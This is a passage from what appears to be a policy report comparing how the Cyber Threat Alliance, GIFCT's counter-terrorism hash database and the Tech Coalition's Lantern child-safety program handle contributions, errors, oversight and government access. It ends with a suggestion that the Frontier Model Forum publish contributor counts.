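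Companies may find the rules hard to follow under pressure. BSR warned that although Lantern is voluntary, the law could push companies to act on every signal, or to act automatically. A company that did nothing after a warning and later turned out to have hosted an abuser would have to justify its inaction, whereas wrongly closing an account does the company little harm.

Agreement between companies can also create false confidence. After Meta shared signals about a suspect in Brazil, Roblox and Discord found that some of the signals matched accounts they had already removed, and the Tech Coalition presents these matches as support for the earlier removals. The matches are good support if each company found the accounts independently, but they would add nothing if the companies had all started from the same tip.

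Only the company that uploaded a Lantern signal can remove it. Members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, some because the permitted storage period had ended. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each removed signal. This helps protect the privacy of anyone wrongly accused, but it also means nobody can count how many of the removed signals were mistakes.

### Who oversees the exchanges

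Large companies have a lot of influence over all three exchanges. When the Cyber Threat Alliance became a non-profit, its founders received automatic seats on its board and committees. Meta provides Lantern's platform for free, and three of the four cases that the Tech Coalition describes in detail began with Meta's investigations. At the end of 2024, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube made up GIFCT's entire operating board.

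GIFCT responded to this criticism by changing its bylaws in 2024 so that the board could expand, and Discord and Twitch won seats for 2026. Twitch belongs to Amazon, so Discord is the only one of the two that isn't part of a technology giant. GIFCT also has a committee of members from governments, universities and civil society that advises the board but doesn't control it.

Critics also objected to what the database covered. It began with images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. A human rights assessment by BSR found a widespread view that this reflected a bias toward Islamist content over white supremacist content, as GIFCT acknowledged. In July 2021, GIFCT (2021) set out how to broaden the criteria, and the database now accepts attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda documents, but by the end of 2024 it contained only about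 200 distinct items of text.

The earlier decision, in 2019, to accept footage filmed by attackers had a larger effect on the database. Three far-right attacks, in Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo, account for 57% of the hashes linked to particular incidents, or about 7% of the whole database.

According to GIFCT (2022), its staff took over the hash-sharing database from the member companies and ran a first quality check on a sample of hashes. Outside experts have had some access to the database. In 2024, researchers from START, a US terrorism research consortium, examined how members used it and recommended ways to make it more accurate and transparent. GIFCT promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to implement the recommendations during 2025.

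For Lantern, BSR recommended an advisory board with varied expertise, and suggested exploring independent audits and access for trusted researchers once the program had matured. The Tech Coalition's 2025 report describes two further reviews by BSR but no independent audit of the signals. BSR has made substantial criticisms, but both exchanges chose to hire it, so it is a weak substitute for an auditor they could not dismiss.

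Lantern also has to guard against misuse by governments. According to BSR, members agree to refuse direct contributions to the database from government officials, challenge official attempts to gain access, and disclose such attempts within 14 days. Without rules like these, a government could use a child safety system to look for people for unrelated reasons.

| | Cyber Threat Alliance | Counter-terrorism database | Lantern |
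|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Compulsory, with a graded minimum | Not a condition of membership | Expected, but comments and reports of outcomes also count |
| Action on a match | Each vendor decides, and can block automatically | Each platform decides | Each company must investigate first |
| Public reporting | Occasional totals of members and indicators | Annual figures, mostly on the database's contents | Annual figures on contributors and outcomes, with inactive members named |
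| Oversight | Run by its members | Advisory committee and commissioned reviews | Commissioned human rights reviews |

The exchange with the strictest contribution rule discloses the least. That may be because its members mostly block domains and files, which raises fewer questions about rights than closing people's accounts. The Frontier Model Forum could easily publish a count of contributors, as Lantern does. Its count would reveal more than Lantern's. If the Forum announced that four of its six members had contributed, the other two would expect journalists to ask who they were.
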